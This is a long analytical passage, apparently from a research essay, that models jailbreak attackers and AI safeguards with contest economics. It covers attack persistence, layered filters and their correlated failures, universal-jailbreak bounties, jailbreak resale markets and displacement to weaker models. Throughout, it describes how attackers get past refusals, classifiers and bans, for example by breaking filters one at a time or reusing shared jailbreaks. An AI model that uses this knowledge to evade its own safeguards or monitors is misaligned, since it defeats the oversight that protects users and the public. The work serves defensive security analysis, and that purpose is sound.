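Simple formulas can unintentionally have the same result. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) considers polynomial success functions in which the two sides would swap chances if they swapped efforts. If the polynomial has degree two or less, the cross-partial is always zero. A cubic is the simplest that allows any interaction. An analyst who fits a straight line or a quadratic of this kind to test results has therefore assumed that safeguards don't affect attackers' incentives, regardless of the data.

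A one-sided contest does not necessarily involve less effort. Many economists have argued that both contestants try less when one is much stronger, but Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found no robust theoretical basis for this as a general claim about total effort. In one of their examples, the two sides' efforts don't interact, and giving one side an advantage increases the total.

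### Independent tries and the 63% rule

Many attacks on AI models are a series of tries, any of which might work. If successes arrive at a steady rate as the attacker works, the success function is

P(a, d) = 1 − exp(−a · h(d)),

where h(d) is the rate of success per unit of effort, which falls as safeguards improve. The gain from another unit of effort is

P_a = h · exp(−ah).

The two effects from the start of this section are now separate factors. The first, h, is how productive the effort is. The second, exp(−ah), is the chance that everything so far has failed and the attacker still needs to continue. Differentiating with respect to d gives

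P_ad = h′(d) · (1 − ah) · exp(−ah).

Since h′(d) is negative, P_ad is positive when ah is above 1 and negative when ah is below 1. At ah = 1, the chance of success is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Lowering h by 1% makes each unit of effort 1% less productive, but raises the chance that the attacker still needs that effort by about ah percent. If ah is 2, that chance rises by about 2%, twice the fall in productivity.

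The attacker's optimal effort is ln(Vh/c)/h, or zero if Vh is less than c. With V = 100 and c = 1, it changes with h as follows.

| Success rate per unit of effort (h) | Best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.027 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.0125 | 18 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

As in the ratio contest, effort rises and then falls as the safeguard gets stronger, but it peaks at a higher success rate. If 55% of determined attackers get past a safeguard, a slightly stronger one increases their effort in the ratio contest but reduces it with this function. At 80% or 20%, both functions give the same sign, so a developer may not need to know which is right.

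### Safeguards that always reduce effort

Suppose instead that the safeguard scales down the attacker's overall chance of success by the same proportion, however hard the attacker works:

P(a, d) = f(a) · g(d),

where f rises with effort and g falls with safeguards. The cross-partial is f′(a) · g′(d), which is always negative. The attacker's expected prize is V · f(a) · g(d), so lowering g has exactly the same effect on effort as lowering V. The earlier proof for a fall in V therefore applies, and effort can't rise even after a large change or without diminishing returns.

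Two safeguards that could both accurately be described as making attacks half as effective can have opposite effects on the effort of the attacker in the last table. With h at 0.10, this attacker puts in 23 units of effort and succeeds 90% of the time. If a safeguard halves the success rate per unit of effort, they increase their effort to 32 and still succeed 80% of the time. If a safeguard instead halves the overall chance of success at every level of effort, they cut their effort to 16 and succeed only 40% of the time.

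Nagaraj and Lee use the product form in a model of an arms race between attackers and defenders with AI agents. Prevention means removing or hardening what an attacker could exploit. The attacker's gain is proportional to u · exp(−θd), where u is effort, d is the amount of prevention and θ is how effective it is. The cost of effort rises with its square, so the attacker's best level of effort is also proportional to exp(−θd). If more prevention halves this factor, the attacker halves their effort, and expected harm falls to a quarter because each unit of effort also does half as much expected harm.

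Nagaraj and Lee distinguish partial prevention from deleting a capability altogether, for example by making a dangerous action unavailable to an agent. Deletion reduces the harm through that capability to zero, however hard the attacker tries. With partial prevention, a capable enough attacker can still do a great deal of harm through what remains.

The model's result that prevention always deters follows from its assumption that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to effort, without any ceiling. A safeguard can provoke more effort only if the attacker would otherwise stop early because they had probably already succeeded, and under this assumption the attacker never gets close to certain success. The model therefore isn't evidence that a given preventive safeguard would reduce effort, unless there is reason to think the safeguard works the way the model assumes.

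### Safeguards that only stop easy attempts

A safeguard can also have a positive cross-partial everywhere. Suppose a direct request works with probability p₀(d), and an attacker who is refused can still succeed through effort, with probability f(a):

P(a, d) = p₀(d) + [1 − p₀(d)] · f(a).

If the safeguard lowers p₀ but leaves f unchanged, P_ad is −p₀′(d) · f′(a), which is positive. The safeguard makes success without effort less likely but doesn't make effort less productive.

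In this example, f(a) = 1 − exp(−0.1a), the unit cost is still 1, and the safeguard cuts the success rate of direct requests from 60% to 10%.

| Value of success | Effort before | Effort after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 14 | 22 | 90% | 90% |

The safeguard works very well against the casual user in the first row. It leads the second user to look for a jailbreak. The determined attacker in the third row puts in over 50% more effort and succeeds as often as before. A developer that tests the safeguard only with direct requests will see a large improvement in all three cases. This possibility cannot arise in Zhuang and Bier's model, where an attack with no effort always fails.

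### Matching the function to the safeguard

To choose between these functions, a developer needs to know at what point the safeguard affects the attack.

| What the safeguard affects | Success function | Effect of a stronger safeguard on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds a weakness first | a / (a + d) | Raises it above 50% success, lowers it below |
| Each try separately | 1 − exp(−a · h(d)) | Raises it above 63% success, lowers it below |
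| The whole attack, whatever the effort | f(a) · g(d) | Always lowers it |
| Only requests that take no effort | p₀(d) + [1 − p₀(d)] · f(a) | Always raises it |

The ratio contest suits a race. Kirkegaard describes one way to derive it, in which each unit of effort gives a side one random draw and the side with the best draw wins. If every draw is equally likely to be the best, the attacker's chance of winning is their share of all the draws, a / (a + d). Paying researchers to find jailbreaks may resemble this if the researchers and attackers are searching for the same weaknesses and the developer fixes what its researchers find first.

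The exponential function suits a filter that judges each request separately, provided that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, which is a strong assumption. If the filter recognises the attacker's whole approach, repeating it won't help, and a thousand failures may be little more informative than ten. The safeguard then determines whether the approach can work at all, which is closer to the product form. An attacker who learns from failures, by contrast, becomes more productive over time, and the function has to allow for that.

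The product form fits a barrier that the attacker's effort doesn't affect. For example, an attacker might hijack a company's AI agent to steal money but be unable to tell in advance whether that agent can make payments. Work on the hijacking raises f. If the company removes payment access from half of its agents, it halves g, however hard the attacker works on the hijacking. But if the attacker can look for agents that still have access, effort does affect the barrier and the product form no longer holds.

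The last function fits refusal training that teaches a model to decline plainly worded requests but not disguised ones. But most safeguards probably stop nearly all direct requests and also make jailbreaks somewhat harder to find. The sign then depends on which change is larger for a given attacker.

A developer can often narrow this down by having testers spend different amounts of effort with and without the safeguard. If the safeguard prevents the same proportion of successes at every level of effort, the product form fits. If that proportion falls as effort increases, repeated attempts are weakening some of the protection, and the safeguard may increase effort among attackers who usually succeed.

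### Why the developer's incentive has the opposite sign

The developer also responds to attackers. Suppose each successful attack costs it L and a unit of safeguards costs k, so that its payoff is

W(a, d) = −L · P(a, d) − k · d.

The developer's cross-partial, which shows how more attacker effort changes its gain from another unit of safeguards, is

W_ad = −L · P_ad.

The attacker's is V · P_ad. Since V and L are both positive, the two always have opposite signs, unless both are zero. Kirkegaard notes that the same is true of two-player contests in general, because the players' chances of winning add up to one, so anything that raises one player's chance lowers the other's by the same amount. A developer and an attacker with these payoffs therefore can't both treat the other's action as a strategic substitute, or both treat it as a strategic complement.

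In the ratio contest, an attacker who usually loses reduces their effort when safeguards improve, while the developer adds safeguards when attacks increase. An attacker who usually wins tries harder when safeguards improve, but the developer spends less when attacks increase, because each unit of safeguards then achieves little. Zhuang and Bier found that their defender responds both ways, spending more on protection as attacks intensify, then less, and eventually nothing against an overwhelming attack. In either case, one side does less when the other does more, so an arms race in which each side keeps responding to the other's increases with its own needs some further cause.

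A payoff term that depends on only one side's choice can't break the rule, because it drops out of the cross-partial. For example, the revenue a developer loses when its filters refuse harmless requests affects how many safeguards it wants, but not the sign of its response to attacks. To break the rule, a term has to depend on both sides' choices, a and d, and enter the two payoffs differently.

Some safeguards, such as bans, raise the attacker's unit cost without directly changing the developer's loss. In the ratio contest at d = 4, with V = 100, the attacker's cross-partial is 0.15. If another unit of safeguards also raises the cost of each unit of effort by 0.20, the cross-partial falls to −0.05, and the attacker treats safeguards as a substitute, reducing effort as safeguards increase. The developer's cross-partial is still negative, so each side treats the other's action as a substitute.

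The cost of reviewing flagged requests can have the same result on the developer's side. If stricter filters flag a larger share of attempts and people check every flagged attempt, a wave of attacks makes strict filters more expensive to run. A developer might then relax its filters during the wave, even though attackers usually fail and stricter filters would discourage them.

Other terms can make each side treat the other's action as a complement, which allows escalation. If hobbyists gain more prestige from beating a stronger safeguard, they may try harder as it improves, even when they usually fail. The developer is then the favourite, so it responds to their attempts by strengthening the safeguard again. Escalation is also possible if the damage from a successful attack, L, rises with the attacker's effort, a. The developer then has a reason to add safeguards against a determined attacker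 even when the attacker usually wins.

The rule can also fail when attackers compete with one another, for example to be the first to publish a jailbreak. With three or more contestants, one contestant's loss no longer exactly equals another's gain. In Kirkegaard's mixture model, when two similar contestants compete, one's effort doesn't affect the other's incentive. With three or more, Kirkegaard shows that every contestant treats the others' efforts as substitutes.

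## Counting attempts: who starts, who persists and what one more layer does

In most of the examples so far, attackers decided in advance how much work to do. Someone sending requests to an AI model can usually try something, see whether it works and then decide whether to try again. The number of attempts then depends on luck as well as incentives, and a stronger safeguard can lead to more attempts without making anyone more determined.

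Let q be the probability that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, c the cost of an attempt, and V the value of a success to the attacker. An attempt yields qV on average, so it is worth making if qV is greater than c. If q never changes, a failure doesn't affect the value of the next attempt. An attacker who found the first attempt worthwhile will therefore continue until one succeeds, which takes 1/q attempts on average and leaves an expected profit of V − c/q.

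Suppose success is worth $20 and each attempt costs $1.

| Chance per attempt (q) | Average attempts | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $15 |
| 10% | 10 | $10 |
| 6% | 17 | $3 |
| 4% | 0 | $0 |

As q falls, attempts keep rising until q reaches c/V (5% here), then drop to zero. In the ratio contest, by contrast, effort peaks when the odds are even and then declines gradually. The success rate drops from 100% to zero at the c/V threshold, because everyone who starts above it eventually succeeds. A safeguard that isn't strong enough to deter an attacker therefore only makes success slower and more expensive.

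The attacker's willingness to persist doesn't change along the way. Someone prepared to make up to n attempts has an expected payoff of

U = (V − c/q) · [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

As long as V is greater than c/q, a larger n is always better for the attacker. This attacker is willing to try without limit whether q is 20% or 6%, but ends up making more attempts at 6%. A developer that sees more attempts in its logs therefore can't conclude that its attackers have become more motivated.

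But many attackers have a limited budget, so *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), on the misuse of AI agents, treats testing as a search for a first success before the budget runs out. Suppose someone can make at most 50 attempts and values success highly enough to use them all. If q is 10%, they almost always succeed, after about 10 attempts. At 1% they succeed 40% of the time and make 40 attempts on average, and at 0.1% they succeed 5% of the time and make 49. Once the budget limits the number of attempts, stronger safeguards barely change that number but reduce successes almost in proportion to q.

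Researchers can estimate c/q, the average effort per success, by dividing the average effort per attack by the success rate. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before answering. The average success rate across seven kinds of automated attack fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, so an attacker needs about seven runs per success instead of 1.3. That deters only people who value a success at less than the effort of seven runs, and the rest make about five times as many runs as before. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks the estimate down further into the price of an attempt, the number of candidate jailbreaks and the attempts needed to check each one.

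### Learning when to give up

Attackers rarely know q. Ten failures in a row may be bad luck, or the approach may be one that can't work. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed this kind of problem as a choice between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option either produces rewards at random times or never produces any. The longer people try it without success, the less likely they think it is to ever produce a reward. Once that belief falls to a cut-off, they switch to the safe option for good.

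For an attacker, let p be the probability they assign to the safeguard being beatable by their methods. If it is beatable, each attempt works with probability q, and if not, none will. The next attempt is worth p · q · V. Each failure multiplies the odds that the safeguard is beatable, p/(1 − p), by 1 − q, and the attacker gives up when p falls to

p = c / (qV).

The attacker only has to consider the next attempt, because another failure would make the one after it even less attractive. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) finds that this kind of short-sighted cut-off rule is optimal in a class of search problems it calls monotone. V must include any later gains from success, so someone looking for a universal jailbreak will persist longer than the value of the first answer would suggest.

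The next table shows an attacker who initially gives the safeguard a 50% chance of being beatable, with V at $100 and c at $1.

| Chance per attempt if beatable | Failures before giving up | Chance of giving up on a beatable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 4% |
| 10% | 21 | 11% |
| 4% | 27 | 33% |
| 3% | 23 | 50% |
| 2% | 0 | 100% |

Persistence again rises and then falls, but now, even before the safeguard deters attackers from starting, more of them give up when they could have beaten it. In the last row, an attacker who knew that the safeguard was beatable would continue until they succeeded, since each attempt would be worth $2 and cost $1. Doubt about whether it can be beaten is the only reason this attacker doesn't start.

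A developer might instead make it less likely that the attacker's methods can work at all. Attackers who realise this give up after fewer failures. With q at 10%, someone who starts with a p of 50% gives up after 21 failures, someone who starts at 20% gives up after 8, and someone who starts at 10% never tries. The average number of attempts can still rise at first as p falls. An attacker who is rightly certain that the safeguard is beatable makes 10 on average, while one who rightly gives it a 50% chance makes about 15, because half the time all 21 attempts fail. The overall chance of success is p · [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ], which is the product form from the previous section, with p as the barrier that effort can't affect. But newcomers who don't know that the approach no longer works, and still start at 50%, will each make 21 attempts before giving up.

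### Adding up over many attackers

A deployed model faces many attackers, who value success very differently. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $1 and every attacker knows q. Success is worth $20 to each of 1,000 attackers, $2,000 to each of another 100, and $1,000,000 to one more.

| Chance per attempt (q) | Attackers who try | Expected attempts | Successful attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,101 | 11,010 | 1,101 |
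| 0.01 | 101 | 10,100 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 101,000 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

The first improvement stops 1,000 of the 1,101 attackers, but attempts fall by only 8% because the remaining 101 each need ten times as many attempts. The second stops nobody and increases attempts tenfold. The third stops 100 of the remaining 101 attackers. A developer that judged these improvements by the number of attempts would think the first had achieved almost nothing, although it stopped more people than the other two combined.

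The number of attempts also changes abruptly between the rows. It falls from about 22,000 when q is just above 0.05 to about 2,000 when q is just below it, because the 1,000 attackers with the least to gain drop out.

In a larger population, values are spread more smoothly. Attackers try if V is greater than c/q, and each makes 1/q attempts. If the share of attackers with a value above x falls as x^(−k), the number who try is proportional to q^k, and total attempts are proportional to

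q^k · (1/q) = q^(k−1).

Stronger safeguards therefore reduce total attempts only if k is greater than 1. If k is 2, halving q cuts the number of attackers to a quarter and halves total attempts. If k is 1, the number of attackers halves and total attempts stay the same. If k is 0.5, the number of attackers falls by 29% but total attempts rise by 41%. The number of successful attackers falls in all three cases.

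To estimate k, a researcher would need to know how many people would be willing to attack at several levels of cost. The available evidence is much cruder. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a study of leaked source code from a service that advertised AI for hackers. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Most people with some interest in misuse may therefore have a low V, though some of those who didn't pay may have distrusted the seller. A researcher can't tell from one group of customers how quickly the number of willing attackers falls as the price rises from hundreds of dollars to many thousands, the range that matters for a strong safeguard.

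The attackers who remain are also the ones with the most to gain. In the table, the number of successful attackers falls from 1,101 to 1, while the total value of their successes falls only from $1.22 million to $1 million. If harm were proportional to V, stopping 99.9% of successful attackers would prevent 18% of the harm. Harm often isn't proportional to V, since a criminal may cause far more damage than he earns, so a developer has to estimate the harm from each group separately.

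### What a second layer adds

Developers often strengthen safeguards by adding another layer. Suppose a model has one filter that lets through 10% of attempts, and the developer adds a second that also lets through 10%, independently of the first. If an attempt has to get past both at once and the attacker can't tell which one stopped it, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the attacker needs 100 attempts on average.

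If the attacker can tell which filter blocked a request, and can keep what worked against one while working on the other, getting past both takes about 20 attempts, or about 10 for each filter.

Suppose an attacker values success at $50, pays $1 per attempt and needs 10 attempts to pass one filter, for a profit of $40. A second filter stops this attacker if they must pass both blindly, because the 100 attempts required would cost more than success is worth. If they can solve the filters one at a time, the second filter only doubles the number of attempts to 20, which still leaves a profit of $30. A third filter widens the gap to 1,000 attempts blindly versus about 30 one at a time.

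*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier research in which a team defeated a series of safeguards by breaking them one after another. Where an attacker can do this, a developer that multiplies the layers' pass rates together will greatly overestimate how much work an attack takes.

### Layers that share weaknesses

Multiplying pass rates also gives the wrong answer if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. For two layers that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attempts, the share that passes both is

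p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is zero if the layers fail independently. If both let through 10%, a ρ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same attempts.

With two 10% filters, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% · ρ. The attacker with a $50 prize needs a success rate above 2%, so a correlation of just over 0.11 is enough to make the attack worthwhile again, even if the attacker can't tell the filters apart. At a correlation of 0.4, the attacker needs 22 attempts on average, about as many as someone who solves the filters one at a time.

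*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been stopped. Some layers were AI judges, which are models that decide whether to allow a proposed action. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text.

| Layers | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
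|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules missing 13.4%, plus a judge missing 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If attempts resembled these test cases, an attacker would need about 10 attempts to get past one judge, 19 to get past two, and 80 to get past a judge with fixed rules. Using judges from different companies helped little. Some of the overlap arose because certain cases were hard for every judge. Estimates of that share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

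Testing each layer separately doesn't show how much it adds to the combined system. When Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud-computing risks, the rule layer on its own missed 20% fewer actions, but any three of the judges together would already have stopped every extra action it caught.

The figure of 80 attempts is unlikely to hold against a real attacker. The test cases didn't adapt to the safeguards, and someone who learned the rules could write actions that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't designed for. A layer that rarely stops anything adds little protection, even if it fails independently of the other layer.

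### Tests against people and programs that adapt

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguard layers against automated attacks that adapted to each one. Their main target was an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. With no added layers, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. One layer, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut this to 3%. Another cut it to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference.

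A different type of automated attack, using a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time. Another layer blocked every attack of one kind and none of another. A layer's q therefore varies between attackers, and a layer that looks redundant against today's attacks may be useful against others.

The researchers also attacked the layers as a complete system. In every comparison with enough data, attacks succeeded more often than the separate tests had implied. The complete system also refused 83% of harmless test requests, not the 60% implied by the separate tests. Most of these layers therefore inconvenienced ordinary users without hindering this attacker. The percentages would probably differ for a modern model, but a developer who tests layers one at a time could misjudge the complete system in the same way.

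Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for a commercial system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The company invited people to look for universal jailbreaks using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

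| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 53,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 114,000 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity, then the probe and a filter combined | 1 | 198,000 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last figure is based on one discovery. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, we would expect testers to find about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but there would still be roughly a 12% chance of their finding one or none.

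The figure of 1 in 198,000 averages over testers of different abilities, so it isn't the q of a skilled attacker either. Many of the testers' queries were also presumably steps towards a jailbreak rather than complete attempts. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

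In the last two systems, the first stage checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the second, which decides whether to block them. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so these systems aren't two barriers in a row either. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, 19% would succeed, compared with 1% if either stage could block an attack alone.

This arrangement lets the first stage flag many requests without the system refusing many harmless ones. In the newest system, the first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, but the whole system refuses only 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first generation of filters. If the first stage missed only 1% of attacks and the second still missed 10% of those it received, about 11% of attacks would succeed. The second stage therefore mainly reduces costs and mistaken refusals, which lets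 the developer make the first stage stricter.

The newest system also benefits from having layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a filter were more independent than those of two filters, and Yang found a similar pattern for fixed rules and judges. Both results suggest that a developer choosing another layer should consider which successful attacks it would have stopped, rather than how accurate it is by itself.

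### When one attacker's work serves many

The discussion so far applies to attackers who must each find their own jailbreak. If one person can find a jailbreak that others can reuse, the effort of finding it doesn't deter the people who reuse it.

With q at 0.0001, finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 on average, so in the population above only the attacker with a $1,000,000 prize would look for one. But if that attacker also sold it for slightly under $2,000, all 100 attackers in the middle group would buy it, bringing in about $200,000. A price slightly under $20 would attract the other 1,000 as well, but would bring in only about $22,000. A seller who had to choose one price would therefore leave out the largest group, unless they could charge each group a different price. If a buyer then published the jailbreak, everyone could get it for free.

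Safeguards that stop almost everyone from finding a jailbreak may not stop them from using one that someone else has found. The number of successful attackers could thus rise from 1 to 101 or 1,101, even though finding one still takes 10,000 attempts.

Sharing results can also reduce the amount of searching. Keller and colleagues showed that when everyone can see everyone else's results, people free-ride on others' attempts. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the group gives up at the same level of pessimism as one person working alone. A hundred attackers who would each give up after 21 failures would make 2,100 failed attempts in total if they worked in secret against an unbeatable safeguard. If they shared every result, they would give up after about 21 in total.

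A seller has more reason to persist because other people will pay for what the seller finds. If ten buyers would each pay $100, the prize rises from $100 to $1,000 and the seller gives up after 44 failures instead of 21. Without that income, members of a community that shares freely may stop searching sooner than would be best for the group.

A single attacker can also spread the effort of finding a bypass over repeated use. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes an operator who compromised nine Mexican government agencies. Anthropic's model refused at first, but the operator found a way past the refusals that kept working in later sessions. The recovered records contain 1,088 prompts from 34 sessions, so finding the bypass was probably a small part of the total effort.

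### Jailbreak markets in 2025 and 2026

In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, based on research covering July 2025 to July 2026, Stevens reports that people share and sell jailbreaks on forums, code-sharing sites, Telegram channels and marketplaces. Much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. Users have since moved towards repeatable procedures that retry automatically and test several models. Automation lowers c, so an attack can be worthwhile at a q that would once have deterred it.

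People may also look for others' results before trying a jailbreak themselves. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, describes a forum user who asked whether anyone had already tested a jailbreak on Anthropic's newest models. The user also said that Telegram channels sold jailbreak prompts cheaply. Another person claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 within a day of its release and gave away the method. ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify such claims. Also, one question on a forum doesn't show that people delay their own attempts.

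An attacker can publish a free jailbreak and later profit from it. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) follows a Russian-speaking criminal who posted a free jailbreak tutorial in March 2026 and was selling an AI tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems by June. The tutorial gave him an audience to sell to. He also offered the first 50 testers free access and looked for business partners, according to *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026).

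Some buyers don't have to jailbreak a model themselves. Check Point describes EvilTokens, a phishing service whose operators built the jailbreak into the product so that customers need no knowledge of AI. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal.ai sells jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok at five price levels. With this kind of pricing, a seller can reach both customers who will pay only a little and those who will pay more.

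Fraud limits these markets. Sellers on underground marketplaces charge between $60 and $700 for supposedly unrestricted AI, but the service in the Коммерсантъ report whose code leaked was an ordinary open model instructed to pretend that it had no restrictions. A buyer who values a working jailbreak at $20 but thinks only one offer in five is genuine will pay at most $4. This makes it harder for honest sellers to recover the cost of finding a jailbreak, unless they can prove that it works.

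A related trade in accounts weakens the effect of bans. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Financial Times report, says that criminals sell access to leading models at discounts of up to 97% and that some sellers replace banned accounts for free. Their customers pay for replacements in the original price, so a ban doesn't make another attempt more expensive. That price may keep some people from starting, but it gives existing customers no reason to stop.

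### How repair limits resale

A jailbreak is worth selling only while it works. Selling it can bring in more per day than using it privately, but may make it stop working sooner, because each customer gives the developer another chance to notice it.

Suppose each use has a probability r of leading the developer to discover the jailbreak and fix it at once. The average number of uses before the fix is then 1/r, however many customers there are. More customers only use it up faster. If buyers pay m for each use, the seller earns m/r on average, and the search is worthwhile only if

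m/r > c/q.

If r is 1% and each use sells for $5, a jailbreak earns $500 on average. At $1 per attempt, searching for one is then profitable only if q is above 0.2%. Doubling the chance of detection raises that threshold to 0.4%, which deters the same sellers as halving q would. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the search for jailbreaks even if it never blocks a request.

In practice a fix takes time, and the delay adds the most uses to popular jailbreaks. If customers use a jailbreak 50 times a day and the developer needs 10 days to fix it after detecting it, they will use it about 600 times before it stops working. Cutting the delay to one day reduces this to 150. For an attacker who keeps the jailbreak private and uses it once a day, the same change only reduces the number of uses from 110 to 101.

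A subscription service has to replace its jailbreak after each fix. If finding a new one costs $10,000 and fixes come every 20 days, the service must earn $500 a day to cover it. At $2 a day each, that takes 250 subscribers, or 2,500 if fixes come every two days.

These calculations assume that each fix forces the seller to start again, but a small variation may still work if a fix blocks only the exact jailbreak the developer found. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* compares fixes for single attacks with fixes for whole families. If there are 100 possible attacks in 10 equal families, and each round of testing tries one at random, fixing every attack individually takes 519 rounds on average, while fixing a whole family at a time takes 29. The broader fix also leaves a seller with fewer variations to offer.

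The market reports don't yet show how well repair works. ZeroFox found Telegram offers for jailbreaks of older Anthropic models but none for Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The newer models may have been harder to jailbreak, but the report appeared only a week after their release, and Anthropic had suspended access in the meantime. Stevens found someone still advertising a ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023, but sellers may keep advertising jailbreaks that no longer work.

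Repair also depends on someone controlling the model. EvilTokens used an OpenAI model for translation but ran its riskiest writing tasks on open-weight models hosted by another company. That host can monitor its customers or close their accounts. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't update the copies other people already run.

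## Checking where a blocked attacker can go instead

So far we have assumed that an attacker who gives up on a model gains nothing. Most real attackers can instead try another model or a method that doesn't involve AI. They switch when an alternative offers more, often long before attacking the first model stops being worthwhile. Attempts on that model can then fall to zero while the total amount of misuse barely changes.

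### The switching point

Suppose success is worth $20,000 to a criminal who uses the best model, and $19,000 if he uses a weaker one. A jailbreak for the weaker model costs him $278 on average, so it offers a net gain of $18,722. If a jailbreak for the best model costs C, he prefers the weaker one once

20,000 − C < 19,000 − 278,

which means once C is above $1,278. With no alternative, he would have kept attacking the best model until C reached $20,000.

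Now suppose the weaker model's help is worth only $2,000 to him. His net gain from using it is then $1,722, so he stays with the best model until C passes $18,278.

In general, an attacker switches from model 1 to model 2 when

C₁ > C₂ + (V₁ − V₂).

The term in brackets is the capability gap, which is the difference in how much the two models' help is worth to this attacker. The switching point is that gap plus the cost of breaking the alternative. A cost of $278 is realistic, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of breaking two of four leading models below $300 in July 2026 and the other two above $14,000.

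| Value of success with the weaker model | Net gain from the weaker model | Cost at which he leaves the best model |
|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | $18,722 | $1,278 |
| $15,000 | $14,722 | $5,278 |
| $8,000 | $7,722 | $12,278 |
| $2,000 | $1,722 | $18,278 |

Suppose the developer of the best model raises C from $1,000 to $15,000. The criminal in the top row leaves, and his profit falls from $19,000 to $18,722. The one in the bottom row stays, and his profit falls from $19,000 to $5,000. A developer who counted attacks would conclude that the safeguard worked completely in the first case and failed in the second, although it barely reduced the profit of the criminal who left.

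### Effort before the switch

An alternative can also lead attackers to leave before stronger safeguards would have reduced their effort. In the ratio contest with V = 100 and c = 1, the attacker's net gain is (10 − √d)². Without an alternative, effort peaks at d = 25 and falls to zero at d = 100. If another model offers a net gain of 36, the attacker leaves at d = 16. Effort rises until then, from 16 units at d = 4 to 24 units at d = 16.

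In this contest, an attacker whose alternative is worth more than a quarter of V therefore never reaches the range in which stronger safeguards discourage effort. The developer would see attackers work harder and harder and then suddenly disappear, and could mistake their move to the alternative for deterrence.

Attackers who are unsure whether they can beat a safeguard also give up sooner when they have an alternative. The attacker in the previous section who valued success at $100 gave up after 21 failures. If the same attacker could switch at any time to an alternative worth $50, beating the safeguard would gain them only $50 more than switching, and they would give up after 14 failures.

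### What hijackers did

The best measurements of displacement come from crimes unrelated to AI. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to study how attacks changed afterward. Their method allows the number of attacks of one type to depend on recent numbers of every type, and estimates how much the level of each type shifted when a policy began. They found fewer hijackings, but more assassinations and more hostage-taking that didn't involve planes.

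*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the replacement attacks outnumbered the hijackings the detectors prevented.

After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the protected compounds increased. Sandler considers those assassinations more harmful to society than the attacks the fortifications prevented.

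The total effect of the metal detectors is less certain than these figures suggest. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. The review found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably counted many of the same attacks. They also depend on a single starting date, which makes it hard to separate the detectors' effect from the effects of other changes in the early 1970s.

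In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were installed, and found a mixture of displacement and its opposite, in which a safeguard also reduces attacks it wasn't designed to prevent.

### What car thieves did

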